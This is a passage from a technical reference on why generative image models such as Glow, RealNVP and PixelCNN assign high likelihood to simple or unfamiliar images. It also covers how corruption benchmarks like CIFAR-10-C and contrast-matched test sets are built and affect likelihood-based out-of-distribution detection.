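| k = 0.5, scale 1/4 | ±1 | −0.50 | −1.39 | −1.89 |
| k = 1, scale 1/4 | ±2 | −2.00 | −1.39 | −3.39 |

*In nats; a higher total means a higher likelihood.*

If the scale stays at 1/8, the greyed patch gains 1.5 nats over its four predicted pixels, all in the latent term. CV-Glow works this way because its coupling layers have no scale. If the network outputs a scale of 1/4 for the smoother patch, the gain is 2.77 nats, or four bits, all in the volume term, and the greyed patch has 16 times the density of the original. A scale that is too large for the errors lowers the density, as the last row shows, so a flow cannot simply output a large s for every image.

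For errors of typical size σ, the best scale is 1/σ and the average total is −ln σ − ½. Halving the errors therefore adds one bit per predicted value, the same gain that the entropy identity gives for halving the contrast at constant divergence. The gain stops when the errors are about as small as the dequantization noise, which can't be predicted from neighbouring values. A real flow stacks many coupling layers, and the later ones work on values that earlier ones have already transformed, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't give the size of the effect in Glow.

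### The same layers on unfamiliar images

To check that trained flows behave this way, Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the outputs s and t of individual layers as pictures. In the first coupling layers of a RealNVP flow trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, −t matched the input equally closely for an ImageNet picture and a CelebA face. A flow with two coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST, filled in the missing pixels of handwritten digits as readily as those of clothes. The scales were largest in the background and in big patches of one colour, where prediction is easiest. This explains why smooth pictures and pictures with large empty backgrounds have such high likelihoods.

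The latent codes also resemble the images. A single code looks like noise, but averaging an image's codes over 40 draws of dequantization noise makes the image's edges clearly visible. In another test, the group encoded images with a flow trained on CelebA, randomly redrew the latent entries for a 10 × 10 square in the middle of each image, and decoded the result. The surroundings stayed almost unchanged and a face appeared in the middle, even when the original was a house number. The flow had therefore learned something about faces, although it still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers.

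Flows can also predict pixels accurately without relying on nearby ones, because earlier layers can pass information to later layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer flow on images of clothes with horizontal masks, so that the layers alternately predicted the bottom half of the image from the top and the top half from the bottom. On digits, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as one would expect after training on clothes, but the second and third layers were almost perfect. No network could infer the top of an unfamiliar digit from its unaltered bottom half, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then used. The researchers call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens under the usual masks.

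### Changing the masks and the networks

If these shortcuts cause the reversal, obstructing them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in RealNVP flows of identical size, with eight coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST or CelebA. The checkerboard mask produced the usual reversal. The horizontal mask, which removes the direct neighbours, improved the ranking, but unfamiliar images still scored higher on average. The cycle mask divides the image into quadrants and updates each one from the previous one, so information from one quadrant passes through the other three before it returns. With this mask, the FashionMNIST flow correctly scored FashionMNIST above MNIST on average, but the CelebA flow still scored CelebA slightly below SVHN.

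The group also kept the masks unchanged and narrowed the networks that compute s and t, by inserting a pair of layers that squeezes the signal down to l numbers. A network with a small l cannot copy its input to its output. On FashionMNIST, flows with l = 100, 50 and 10 all gave clothes higher likelihoods than digits, with more overlap between the two at 100 than at 50 or 10. As l decreased, the digits' likelihood fell while the clothes' likelihood barely changed. At l = 10, the middle layers produced shifts that resembled clothes when the input was a digit. On CelebA, with l between 30 and 150, the ranking improved, but SVHN images still got slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images. Both interventions support the mechanism, but neither fixes the detector for colour images.

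In a third experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on image features instead of pixels. They passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and used its 1,792 output features.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.31 |
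| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The features also contain information that EfficientNet learned from a large set of labelled photographs, which an ordinary density-based detector doesn't have. The CIFAR-10 model still misranks more than a quarter of the pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

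### How little the content contributes

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained small Glow models on 8 × 8 patches to measure how much of the likelihood comes from local detail. The likelihoods from these models had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those from full Glow models, although a patch of this size is too small to show most objects whole. Glow models trained on different datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a huge collection of small web images) also ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair.

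Schirrmeister and colleagues' most direct test separates content from texture. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases determine most of the visible shapes. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, so the result looked like the second image. But the likelihoods Glow assigned to these combined images had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the first image, compared with less than 0.05 for the second.

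Glow's latent code does carry some information about content. The model splits off part of the code at each of three scales, from fine to coarse. When the group swapped the coarsest part between a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image, the objects in the decoded pictures were swapped too. Scoring images by this part alone raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 8.8 to 92.9. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs differ from those of CIFAR-10 mainly in their objects, it rose only from 51.7 to 60.0.

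Local detail also dominates in models without coupling layers. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, compared a full PixelCNN with a local version that predicts each pixel from only 24 nearby ones, seven from each of the three rows above and three to the left.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
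| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

*Bits per dimension; a lower figure means a higher likelihood.*

What the full model learns beyond this small neighbourhood raises log-likelihood by 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and not at all on SVHN. This helps detection, since it raises the likelihood of only the familiar images. But the full model still gives SVHN a log-likelihood 0.99 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's, more than seven times that gain, because SVHN's pixels are easier to predict from their neighbours.

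### Simple images and dense latent regions

Osada and colleagues locate the cause in the latent space instead of the layers. Their hypothesis is that any flow whose latent distribution has a dense region draws simple images towards it, whatever the architecture. The inequality they offer in support, which links an image's complexity to the probability P of a small ball around its code and to the local stretch factor L, comes from a short chain of steps:

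1. Draw codes from a small region around the code z of an image x, and decode them into images similar to x.
2. The flow stretches distances there by at most L, so a code at least ε away from z must belong to an image at least ε/L away from x. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, then bounds the share of such codes by L²/ε² times the mean squared distance between the decoded images and x.
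3. If the decoded images follow a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, their entropy fixes this mean squared distance.
4. The entropy cannot exceed the average length of a lossless code. Images with small compressed files must therefore lie close together.

For images that do not follow a Gaussian, the group replaced the last two steps with a measurement. They encoded six noise pictures of different complexity with Glow, drew 1,024 codes within a fixed radius (0.01, 0.1 or 1) of each picture's code, and decoded them. At each radius, the logarithm of the mean squared distance rose roughly linearly with complexity.

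The argument is weak where it moves from the inequality to the latent density. In 3,072 dimensions, the probability of any small ball under a standard Gaussian is practically zero, both at the centre and far from it. The factor 1 − P is therefore almost exactly 1 everywhere, so a fall in complexity constrains L but hardly constrains P. The claim that codes move towards the centre therefore rests on the group's experiments.

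Besides Glow and CV-Glow, those experiments included iResNet and ResFlow, which limit how much the flow can stretch distances, and IDF, which maps integers to integers and has a volume term of zero. The latent term responded most strongly to complexity in CV-Glow and IDF, less in iResNet and ResFlow, and least in Glow. Similarly, in the patch example, the whole effect goes into the latent term when the scale cannot adapt.

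### Complexity as a second variable

Osada and colleagues conclude that a flow's likelihood is untrustworthy on its own and propose judging it together with complexity. For each training image, they compute the latent term log p(z) and the JPEG2000 file size per pixel value. They fit a mixture of three two-dimensional Gaussians to these pairs and flag test images with low density under the mixture. Both numbers are necessary because complexity separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, which has similar latent terms, and the latent term separates CIFAR-10 from CelebA, which has similar complexity.

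| Unfamiliar images | Glow | ResFlow | iResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | 83.2 | 99.9 | 62.3 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 88.6 | 93.5 | 62.0 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 87.0 | 94.0 | 81.4 |
| LSUN towers | 88.4 | 91.9 | 80.5 |
| Noise averaged over 4 × 4 blocks | 100 | 100 | 10.8 |

*AUROC of the two-variable detector with flows trained on CIFAR-10.*

Glow and ResFlow passed the group's own threshold of 60 on every dataset here, but iResNet failed badly on one kind of noise. When trained on SVHN, the Glow version again passed on every dataset, while the ResFlow version fell below 60 on towers. On 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet images, the Glow version scored 98 or more, but only against averaged noise. The group acknowledges that it tested only differences between datasets, not the harder task of recognising new kinds of object.

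They also tried the method on PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and report a rise from 1.86 to 91.48 for a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The 1.86 baseline seems to have the wrong sign, since Schirrmeister and colleagues measured 97.9 for the plain likelihood of PixelCNN++ on the same pair, and flipping the sign turns 1.86 into 98.14. If all the baselines need flipping, the second variable still raises CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the likelihood fails, from 16.6 to 95.3, but it lowers CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the likelihood already works, from 85.6 to 75.7.

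### Architecture, complexity or estimation error

The evidence that architecture makes flows favour local detail is strongest for Glow. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced its convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 15 to 81, although the model fit the data much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. Lu and colleagues found that even a Glow with random weights partly ranks CIFAR-10 images as the trained one does, with a correlation of 0.48.

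However, architecture cannot be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues found that untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ models had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.02 with their trained versions, so these models acquire their preference for simple images during training. iGPT acquires it even though it is a transformer, with no coupling layers or convolutions. In 2026, *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* confirmed the same bias in a rectified flow, a model that moves images to noise along a continuous path.

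Simple images can score well even when a model is trained only on complex ones. Lu and colleagues showed this by retraining their models on the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. The new models' rankings of the test images correlated with the original rankings at 1.00 for Glow and 0.80 to 0.98 for iGPT and PixelCNN++. After training on a single complex image, the correlation was still at least 0.94 for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++, which seemed to favour images with similar colours and textures. One image contains about a thousand examples of a pixel and its neighbours, which may be enough for a model to learn that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

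Complexity thus predicts the ranking across many kinds of model, but Osada and colleagues' latent-density explanation fits Glow poorly. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images by Glow's total log-likelihood and found a correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term, but only 0.588 with the latent term. Latent density can matter more in constant-volume flows, where only the latent term varies. The ease of predicting pixels from their neighbours explains both cases, because easier prediction can raise either term.

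Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath favour estimation error as the explanation, meaning that the trained model differs from the true distribution of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that training leaves room for such errors. For any model with a bounded density, one can draw balls around the training images small enough to hold at most half of the probability. One can then keep the density inside these balls and move all the remaining probability into tiny balls around some images of house numbers. The new model has exactly the same training score, but its density at the house numbers can be as high as one likes. The training objective alone therefore cannot rule out high densities for unfamiliar images, and the architecture influences where they occur.

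Flows can be trained to avoid this particular error. A RealNVP trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA separated the two cleanly. But SVHN images, which were not used in training, still received likelihoods about as high as CIFAR-10's.

Estimation error and local prediction are therefore compatible explanations, since the model is wrong about unfamiliar images and local prediction explains the direction of the error. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), the model's density peaks sharply around simple images, in regions too small to hold much probability. None of these experiments isolates how much of SVHN's likelihood advantage would remain in a perfect model.

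Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows with coupling layers and only conjectured that their conclusions extend to other designs. The leading design is now TARFlow, according to *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026). It replaces the coupling layers with transformers that process an image as a sequence and predict each element from those before it. Each step still subtracts a predicted shift and divides by a predicted scale, and the volume term is minus the sum of the logarithms of these scales, according to *STARFlow* (2025). Accurate predictions still allow small scales and thus a large volume term, so predictable detail still raises the likelihood, even though the transformers can use distant parts of the image as well as neighbouring ones.

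## How corrupted and contrast-adjusted test sets are built

Researchers need edited images that others can reproduce to measure how an edit changes the likelihood, so many use public benchmarks that apply standard corruptions at fixed strengths. Zhang and colleagues instead rescaled the contrast of whole datasets until a particular model assigned their images the same likelihoods as in-distribution images.

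### The common-corruptions benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure how much accuracy image classifiers lose on corrupted photographs. It contains 75 corrupted versions of each ImageNet validation image, made by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities. It also includes four extra types, one from each family of corruptions, so that researchers can tune their methods without using the 15 test corruptions.

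| Family | The 15 types in ImageNet-C | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The corruptions imitate things that happen to real photographs. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of pictures taken in low light, and shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, sets scattered pixel values to the minimum or maximum. Frosted-glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, and zoom blur averages several enlarged copies of the image. Fog adds a new random cloud pattern to each image, because real fog varies even at the same density.

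CIFAR-10-C does the same for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. With the extra types, it has 19 corruptions, which are all listed by name in `detectors`, a Python library for OOD detection. According to the download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. All the files share one list of labels, so the images are in the same order throughout. Researchers can therefore compare the likelihood of any photograph with those of its 95 corrupted versions.

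The severity numbers are not a common scale. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

This adjustment makes classification errors more comparable, but not likelihoods. Noise and blur at severity 3 may change the log-likelihood by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

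Mu and Gilmer (2019) made a smaller benchmark for handwritten digits, *MNIST-C*, with 15 corruptions. Some, such as fog and frosted-glass blur, also appear in ImageNet-C, while others, such as dotted lines and stripes, suit simple drawings. *HYBOOD* (Lee, Ahn and Choe, 2025) lists the four principles behind the selection: the corruptions should make classifiers less accurate, leave the digit's identity unchanged, be realistic and cover a broad range. It counts 16 types instead of 15, possibly because it includes the unaltered digits.

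### Contrast, noise and blur in the code

YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains an adaptation of the benchmark's released code. The code first divides the pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. Three of the recipes are short:

- Contrast: x′ = m + k(x − m), where m is the mean of the pixel's colour channel in that image.
- Gaussian noise: x′ = x + σn, where n is a new draw from a standard Gaussian for every pixel and channel.
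- Gaussian blur: x′ is a weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours. The weight at a distance of r pixels is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²).

Each recipe then clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and multiplies it by 255. The parameters depend on the size of the image:

| Parameter | Image width | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast factor k | up to 32 pixels | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
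| Contrast factor k | over 64 pixels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Noise σ | up to 32 pixels | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Noise σ | over 64 pixels | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian blur σ, in pixels | up to 32 pixels | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gaussian blur σ, in pixels | over 64 pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

For example, suppose a pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph has a red value of 200, and the photograph's red values average 120. At severity 5, k is 0.15, so the pixel's difference from the mean shrinks from 80 to 12, and its new value is 132. At severities 1 to 4, its new value would be 180, 160, 152 and 144. A darker pixel with a red value of 40 would rise to 108 at severity 5, so the gap between the two pixels would shrink from 160 to 24.

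Every k in the table is below 1, so the contrast corruption only lowers contrast, and clipping never changes the result. The benchmark therefore doesn't test increased contrast, which SVHN images would need in order to score like CIFAR-10 images.

For small images, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels at severity 1 and about 26 at severity 5. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. The pixel's own value gets about 84 percent of the weight at severity 1 and 16 percent at severity 5.

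Defocus blur is meant to average each pixel over a small disc. In the version for small images, the discs at severities 1 to 3 have radii of only 0.3 to 0.5 pixels, so each contains a single pixel. All the blur at these severities comes from a step that smooths the edge of the disc with a Gaussian, so the milder "defocus blur" in CIFAR-10-C is a weak Gaussian blur.

### Contrast matched to a model

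Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of their edit by its effect on the likelihood. The construction, called likelihood matching here, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the ID images and plot a histogram of its log-likelihoods for ID test images.
2. Change the contrast of every image in the OOD set by the same factor k, and plot the histogram for the edited images.
3. Adjust k until the two histograms coincide.

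Choosing a contrast factor requires the model's likelihoods but not its parameters. Zhang and colleagues converted all their datasets to 32 × 32 colour images and used 10,000 test images from each. For greyscale sets, they copied the single channel three times and added a black border. They found a suitable contrast factor for almost every pair of datasets they tried.

| Model trained on | OOD images | k for Glow | k for a VAE |
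|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.0 | 0.4 |

*Contrast factors used by Zhang and colleagues.*

The contrast factor depends on the model as well as the two datasets. MNIST digits need more contrast to match the clothing images under Glow, but less under the VAE. A test set matched for one model may therefore not be matched for another.

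Some of these edits are drastic. At k = 0.12, an image looks almost uniformly grey. At k = 10, if the edit moves values away from 128, every value below about 115 becomes black and every value above about 141 becomes white.

The main text of the paper does not give a formula for the edit, but one of its controls indicates how the edit worked. Zhang and colleagues also changed the contrast of uniform pictures, each a single random shade of grey, by a factor of 0.1. Scaling around each image's own mean would have left these pictures unchanged. The researchers then tested whether the pictures' latent codes, from a Glow model trained on SVHN, followed a Gaussian distribution. The original pictures clearly failed (p ≈ 10⁻⁹) but the edited ones passed (p = 0.54), so the edit must have moved pixel values towards a value shared by all images, such as a fixed grey. This also counts against the idea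 that SVHN needs a factor as high as 2.0 only because the edit preserved differences in brightness between images.

A single factor can shift a histogram and change its width but cannot control its exact shape, so the match is approximate. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average performance under corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, from adversarial robustness, which is worst-case performance for that classifier. Likelihood matching falls between the two because it uses an ordinary edit but tunes the strength against one model. A detector's failure on a matched set therefore shows that changing the contrast can defeat it, but not how often that would happen by accident.

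Zhang and colleagues write CIFAR-10-C(0.12) for CIFAR-10 images whose contrast they multiplied by 0.12. This set is unrelated to the corruption benchmark CIFAR-10-C, although the benchmark's strongest contrast setting, 0.15, is similar. Their MNIST-C(10.0) is likewise unrelated to the benchmark MNIST-C. From here on, "CIFAR-10 at contrast 0.12" means the rescaled set, and "CIFAR-10-C" means only the benchmark.

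### Whether a detector should flag a corrupted image

For a model trained on clean photographs of animals and vehicles, a blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift, because it looks different from the training images but shows the same kind of subject. A photograph of a house number is a semantic shift, because the training images don't include that kind of subject. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shifts, and they use corrupted images in three ways.

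Some papers treat corrupted ID images as OOD images that the detector should flag. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin et al., 2024) tests whether models trained on clean images can tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10-C, and a 200-class version of ImageNet from its corrupted version. The paper's motivation is that unusual noise or blur in specialised imaging equipment can mean that the system has failed. *HYBOOD* also treats CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C as OOD, but tries to separate them from semantic shifts such as SVHN and FashionMNIST.

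Viviers and colleagues formally define semantic and covariate shifts by using a low-pass filter to split an image x into a smooth part x_L and the remaining fine detail x_H. In a semantic shift, the distribution of x_L changes, while the distribution of x_H given x_L stays about the same. In a covariate shift, the distribution of x_H given x_L changes, while the distribution of x_L stays about the same. This definition fits added noise well, but not contrast. Because the filter is linear, lowering contrast shrinks the variation in both parts, so both distributions change. Adding the same amount of brightness everywhere mainly affects x_L, so the definition would class it as a semantic shift even though the image still shows the same thing.

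In full-spectrum evaluation, by contrast, a detector should accept corrupted ID images and flag only images with different content. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for OOD detectors, includes such tests. They suit applications that should still accept a blurry photograph of a dog if the classifier can recognise it.

A third method is to corrupt both the ID and the OOD images. Lee, Yang and colleagues did this in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (March 2026), using 15 corruptions at severity 5. When CIFAR-100 is the ID set, the detector has to accept foggy CIFAR-100 photographs and flag foggy photographs of house numbers. The argument for this design is that fog in front of a car's camera affects familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. Lee and colleagues studied detectors that use a classifier's outputs or internal features, but the test also works for density-based detectors.

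The same output can be correct in one of these tests and wrong in another. A detector with a one-sided likelihood threshold will probably accept a CIFAR-10 photograph at contrast severity 5, because low contrast tends to raise the likelihood. Accepting it is an error if the detector should flag corrupted images, but correct in a full-spectrum evaluation. Rejecting a noisy photograph of a dog is correct in the first test and wrong in the second.

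Two hypothetical detectors show how far the scores can diverge. One responds only to corruption and gives all corrupted images the same high score. The other uses only image content and perfectly separates the in-distribution classes from everything else.

| Detector responds to | Corrupted ID images count as OOD | Full-spectrum evaluation | Both sides corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 100 | 25 | 50 |
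| Content only | 50 | 100 | 100 |

*AUROC, calculated for this reference. In the full-spectrum column, half of the ID images and none of the OOD images have corruptions.*

In the full-spectrum column, the damage detector ranks every corrupted ID image as more suspicious than every OOD image, and it scores clean ID images and OOD images the same. A tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 25. A high score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore little evidence of a detector's quality unless the experimenters state whether they counted corrupted images as ID or OOD.

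### Resizing, file formats and clipping

Resizing an image changes its fine detail, which strongly affects the likelihood. Viviers and colleagues warn that resizing can considerably alter high-frequency statistics. The benchmark treats resizing as a corruption. Its pixelation recipe shrinks an image and enlarges it again, and at severity 1 a 32-pixel image shrinks only to 30 pixels before returning to its original size. If experimenters shrink the OOD images but not the ID images, a detector may respond to the resizing instead of the content.

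The order of the steps matters too. Suppose noise with σ = 0.38, the strongest setting for large images, is added to a photograph 224 pixels wide, which is then shrunk to 32 pixels by averaging blocks of 7 × 7. Ignoring clipping, the averaging divides the noise by seven, to about 0.05, which is between severities 1 and 2 for small images. It also reduces a blur with σ = 6 pixels to about 0.9 pixels. TensorFlow's developers corrected the order of cropping and resizing, as well as the file encoding, in a later version of their own ImageNet-C implementation.

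File formats can add damage beyond the named corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. CIFAR-10-C has no such compression, since its 950,000 images of 3,072 bytes each add up to 2.9 gigabytes, the size of the download. The project's description, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommends using the stored ImageNet-C files instead of recomputing the corruptions, to keep results consistent. For a density-based detector, a useful control is to resize and compress the clean images in the same way as the corrupted ones, so that any remaining difference in likelihood is due to the corruption.

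Clipping makes the effect of noise depend on the image. When the recipe adds Gaussian noise to a black pixel, half of the draws are negative, and clipping returns the pixel to black. The other half make it brighter. At severity 5 for small images, a black background therefore becomes about 10 levels brighter on average. A mid-grey background keeps its average brightness and almost all the noise. The same noise setting therefore affects images with large black areas, such as MNIST digits, differently from most photographs.

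### The mismatch within SVHN

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's official training and test images come from different distributions even before anyone edits them. They compared random sets of 10,000 images by their Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets are in the features of a trained classifier.

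| Dataset | FID between two sets of training images | FID between training and test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.20 | 5.21 |
| SVHN, official split | 3.31 | 16.69 |
| SVHN-Remix | 3.33 | 3.33 |

*Averages over five random draws.*

The mismatch between SVHN's official training and test sets affects likelihoods but barely affects classifiers, which may explain why nobody had noticed it. When Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on the official training images, both gave higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images. Models normally do slightly better on their training images. The researchers conclude that the test set contains a larger share of easy images. To correct this, they created SVHN-Remix by pooling the two sets, shuffling them and splitting them again, keeping each set's original size and number of images per digit. On SVHN-Remix, the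 training images have slightly higher likelihoods, as expected.

This matters most for detectors trained on SVHN. A typicality test takes its normal log-likelihood from the training images, so it can flag a batch of genuine SVHN test images because their average is too high. Larger batches make this worse because their averages vary less, so the same difference stands out more. A one-sided threshold instead rejects fewer genuine test images than intended, which makes the false-alarm rate look better than it is.

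The split can also affect experiments that use SVHN as the OOD set. If a model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigns higher likelihoods to the SVHN test images than to the SVHN training images, it will take a larger increase in contrast to remove the test images' likelihood advantage over CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found their factor of 2.0 with the test images, so the factor for the training images may be lower.

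## What noise, blur and other corruptions do to the likelihood

A change in contrast multiplies coarse shapes and fine texture by the same factor. Blur mainly removes texture, and noise drowns out texture at levels that barely affect coarse shapes. A Gaussian model simple enough to work out by hand shows why noise lowers the likelihood sharply while blur raises it only slightly.

### Noise and blur in a Gaussian model

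This calculation is this reference's own. It uses the waves of an image's Fourier transform, each of which has a spatial frequency, the number of cycles that the wave completes across the image. Suppose a model treats the coefficient c of each wave as an independent Gaussian value with mean 0 and variance S. In photographs, S is large at low frequencies, which carry the broad light and dark areas, and small at high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Each coefficient contributes

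−c²/(2S) − ½ ln(2πS)

to the log-likelihood. Over the training images, c² averages S, so the first term averages −½.

White noise, which is independent at every pixel, adds its variance n to the average of c² at every frequency, and so lowers the average log-likelihood by n/(2S) nats per coefficient. For noise with n = 100, a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels, the reduction is 2 nats where S = 25 but only 0.005 nats where S = 10,000. Blur multiplies each coefficient by a factor h between 0 and 1, which raises the average log-likelihood by (1 − h²)/2 nats. This increase is at most half a nat per coefficient, even if the blur erases the wave completely, whereas the reduction from noise has no limit.

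The table gives the results for a 32 × 32 greyscale image with S = 10,000/f², where f is the frequency. The noise and blur are roughly as strong as those in CIFAR-10-C at severities 1 and 5.

| Frequency f | S | Noise, severity 1 | Noise, severity 5 | Gaussian blur, severity 1 | Gaussian blur, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | −0.005 | −0.03 | +0.002 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 400 | −0.13 | −0.81 | +0.04 | +0.31 |
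| 20 | 25 | −2.00 | −13.00 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| Average over all 1,024 coefficients | | −0.86 | −5.56 | +0.14 | +0.46 |

*Change in log-likelihood, in nats per coefficient.*

Only about 8 percent of the coefficients have a frequency of 5 or less, so fine detail dominates the average. The mildest noise lowers the log-likelihood by nearly twice as much as the strongest blur raises it. After blur of severity 5, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 7 levels returns the average log-likelihood to its original value.

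The variances in this example are realistic. Their typical value (the geometric mean) is about 80. The multivariate Gaussian's score of 4.70 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical variance of about 40, and Glow's score of 3.35 to about 6. Models with better likelihoods on clean images tend to be more sensitive to noise, because they predict fine detail more accurately and so allow for less variation.

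Real flows differ from this model because their scales can adapt to the image. If a flow adjusted its scale perfectly to the noise, the drop in log-likelihood would shrink from n/(2S) to ½ ln(1 + n/S), or from 2 nats to 0.8 in the example with S = 25. Noise would still lower the log-likelihood in such a flow, and blur would still raise it, possibly by more than half a nat.

### Higher likelihood, lower accuracy

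A diffusion model shows the same pattern on real corruptions. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained one on CIFAR-10 with the class label as an extra input. To classify an image, they computed its likelihood under each of the ten labels and chose the label that gave the highest likelihood. The model reached 95.04 percent accuracy on clean test images and 3.11 bits per dimension.

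They then measured likelihood and classifier accuracy for every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using a random tenth of the images to save computing time. Noise lowered the likelihood quickly. Under blur, fog and JPEG compression, the likelihood rose while the accuracy fell. A detector with a one-sided likelihood threshold would therefore be more likely to accept blurred images as the classifier made more mistakes on them.

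The classifier was not especially weak on noise, even though it assigned noisy images low likelihoods. Its average accuracy over the corruptions was 76.2 percent, compared with 74.4 for an ordinary classifier with similar training, and this advantage came entirely from the noise corruptions. Without them, it scored 75.7 and the ordinary classifier 80.2. Low likelihood is compatible with relatively good accuracy on noise because the classifier compares ten likelihoods of the same image, one for each label. If noise lowers all ten by a similar amount, it does not change which label the classifier picks.

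Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the cause is the frequency spectrum of natural images, in which the strength of a wave falls roughly as 1/f with its frequency f. A filter that removes high frequencies should then raise the likelihood of any image, and white noise should lower it. They did not test this hypothesis separately. The Gaussian calculation shows that such a spectrum is enough to produce the effect, but not that it is the cause in a trained network.

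Another of their experiments suggests that the spectrum is only part of the explanation. They blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images in 24 different proportions and averaged the log-likelihoods over 500 pairs. An equal blend of two unrelated images has half the usual variance at every frequency, so the Gaussian model predicts that the log-likelihood will rise by a quarter of a nat per coefficient. But the diffusion model gave blends lower likelihoods than it gave the originals, possibly because a blend of a smooth picture and a busy one keeps much of the busy picture's texture, which makes the smooth areas harder to predict.

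### Nineteen corruptions under two kinds of flow

Viviers and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They trained Glow on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested how well its log-likelihood separated the clean test set from each of the 95 corrupted versions in CIFAR-10-C. They repeated the experiment with 64 × 64 images from a 200-class version of ImageNet and 75 corrupted test sets. They treated corrupted images as OOD in both experiments, so an AUROC below 50 means the corruption raised the likelihood.

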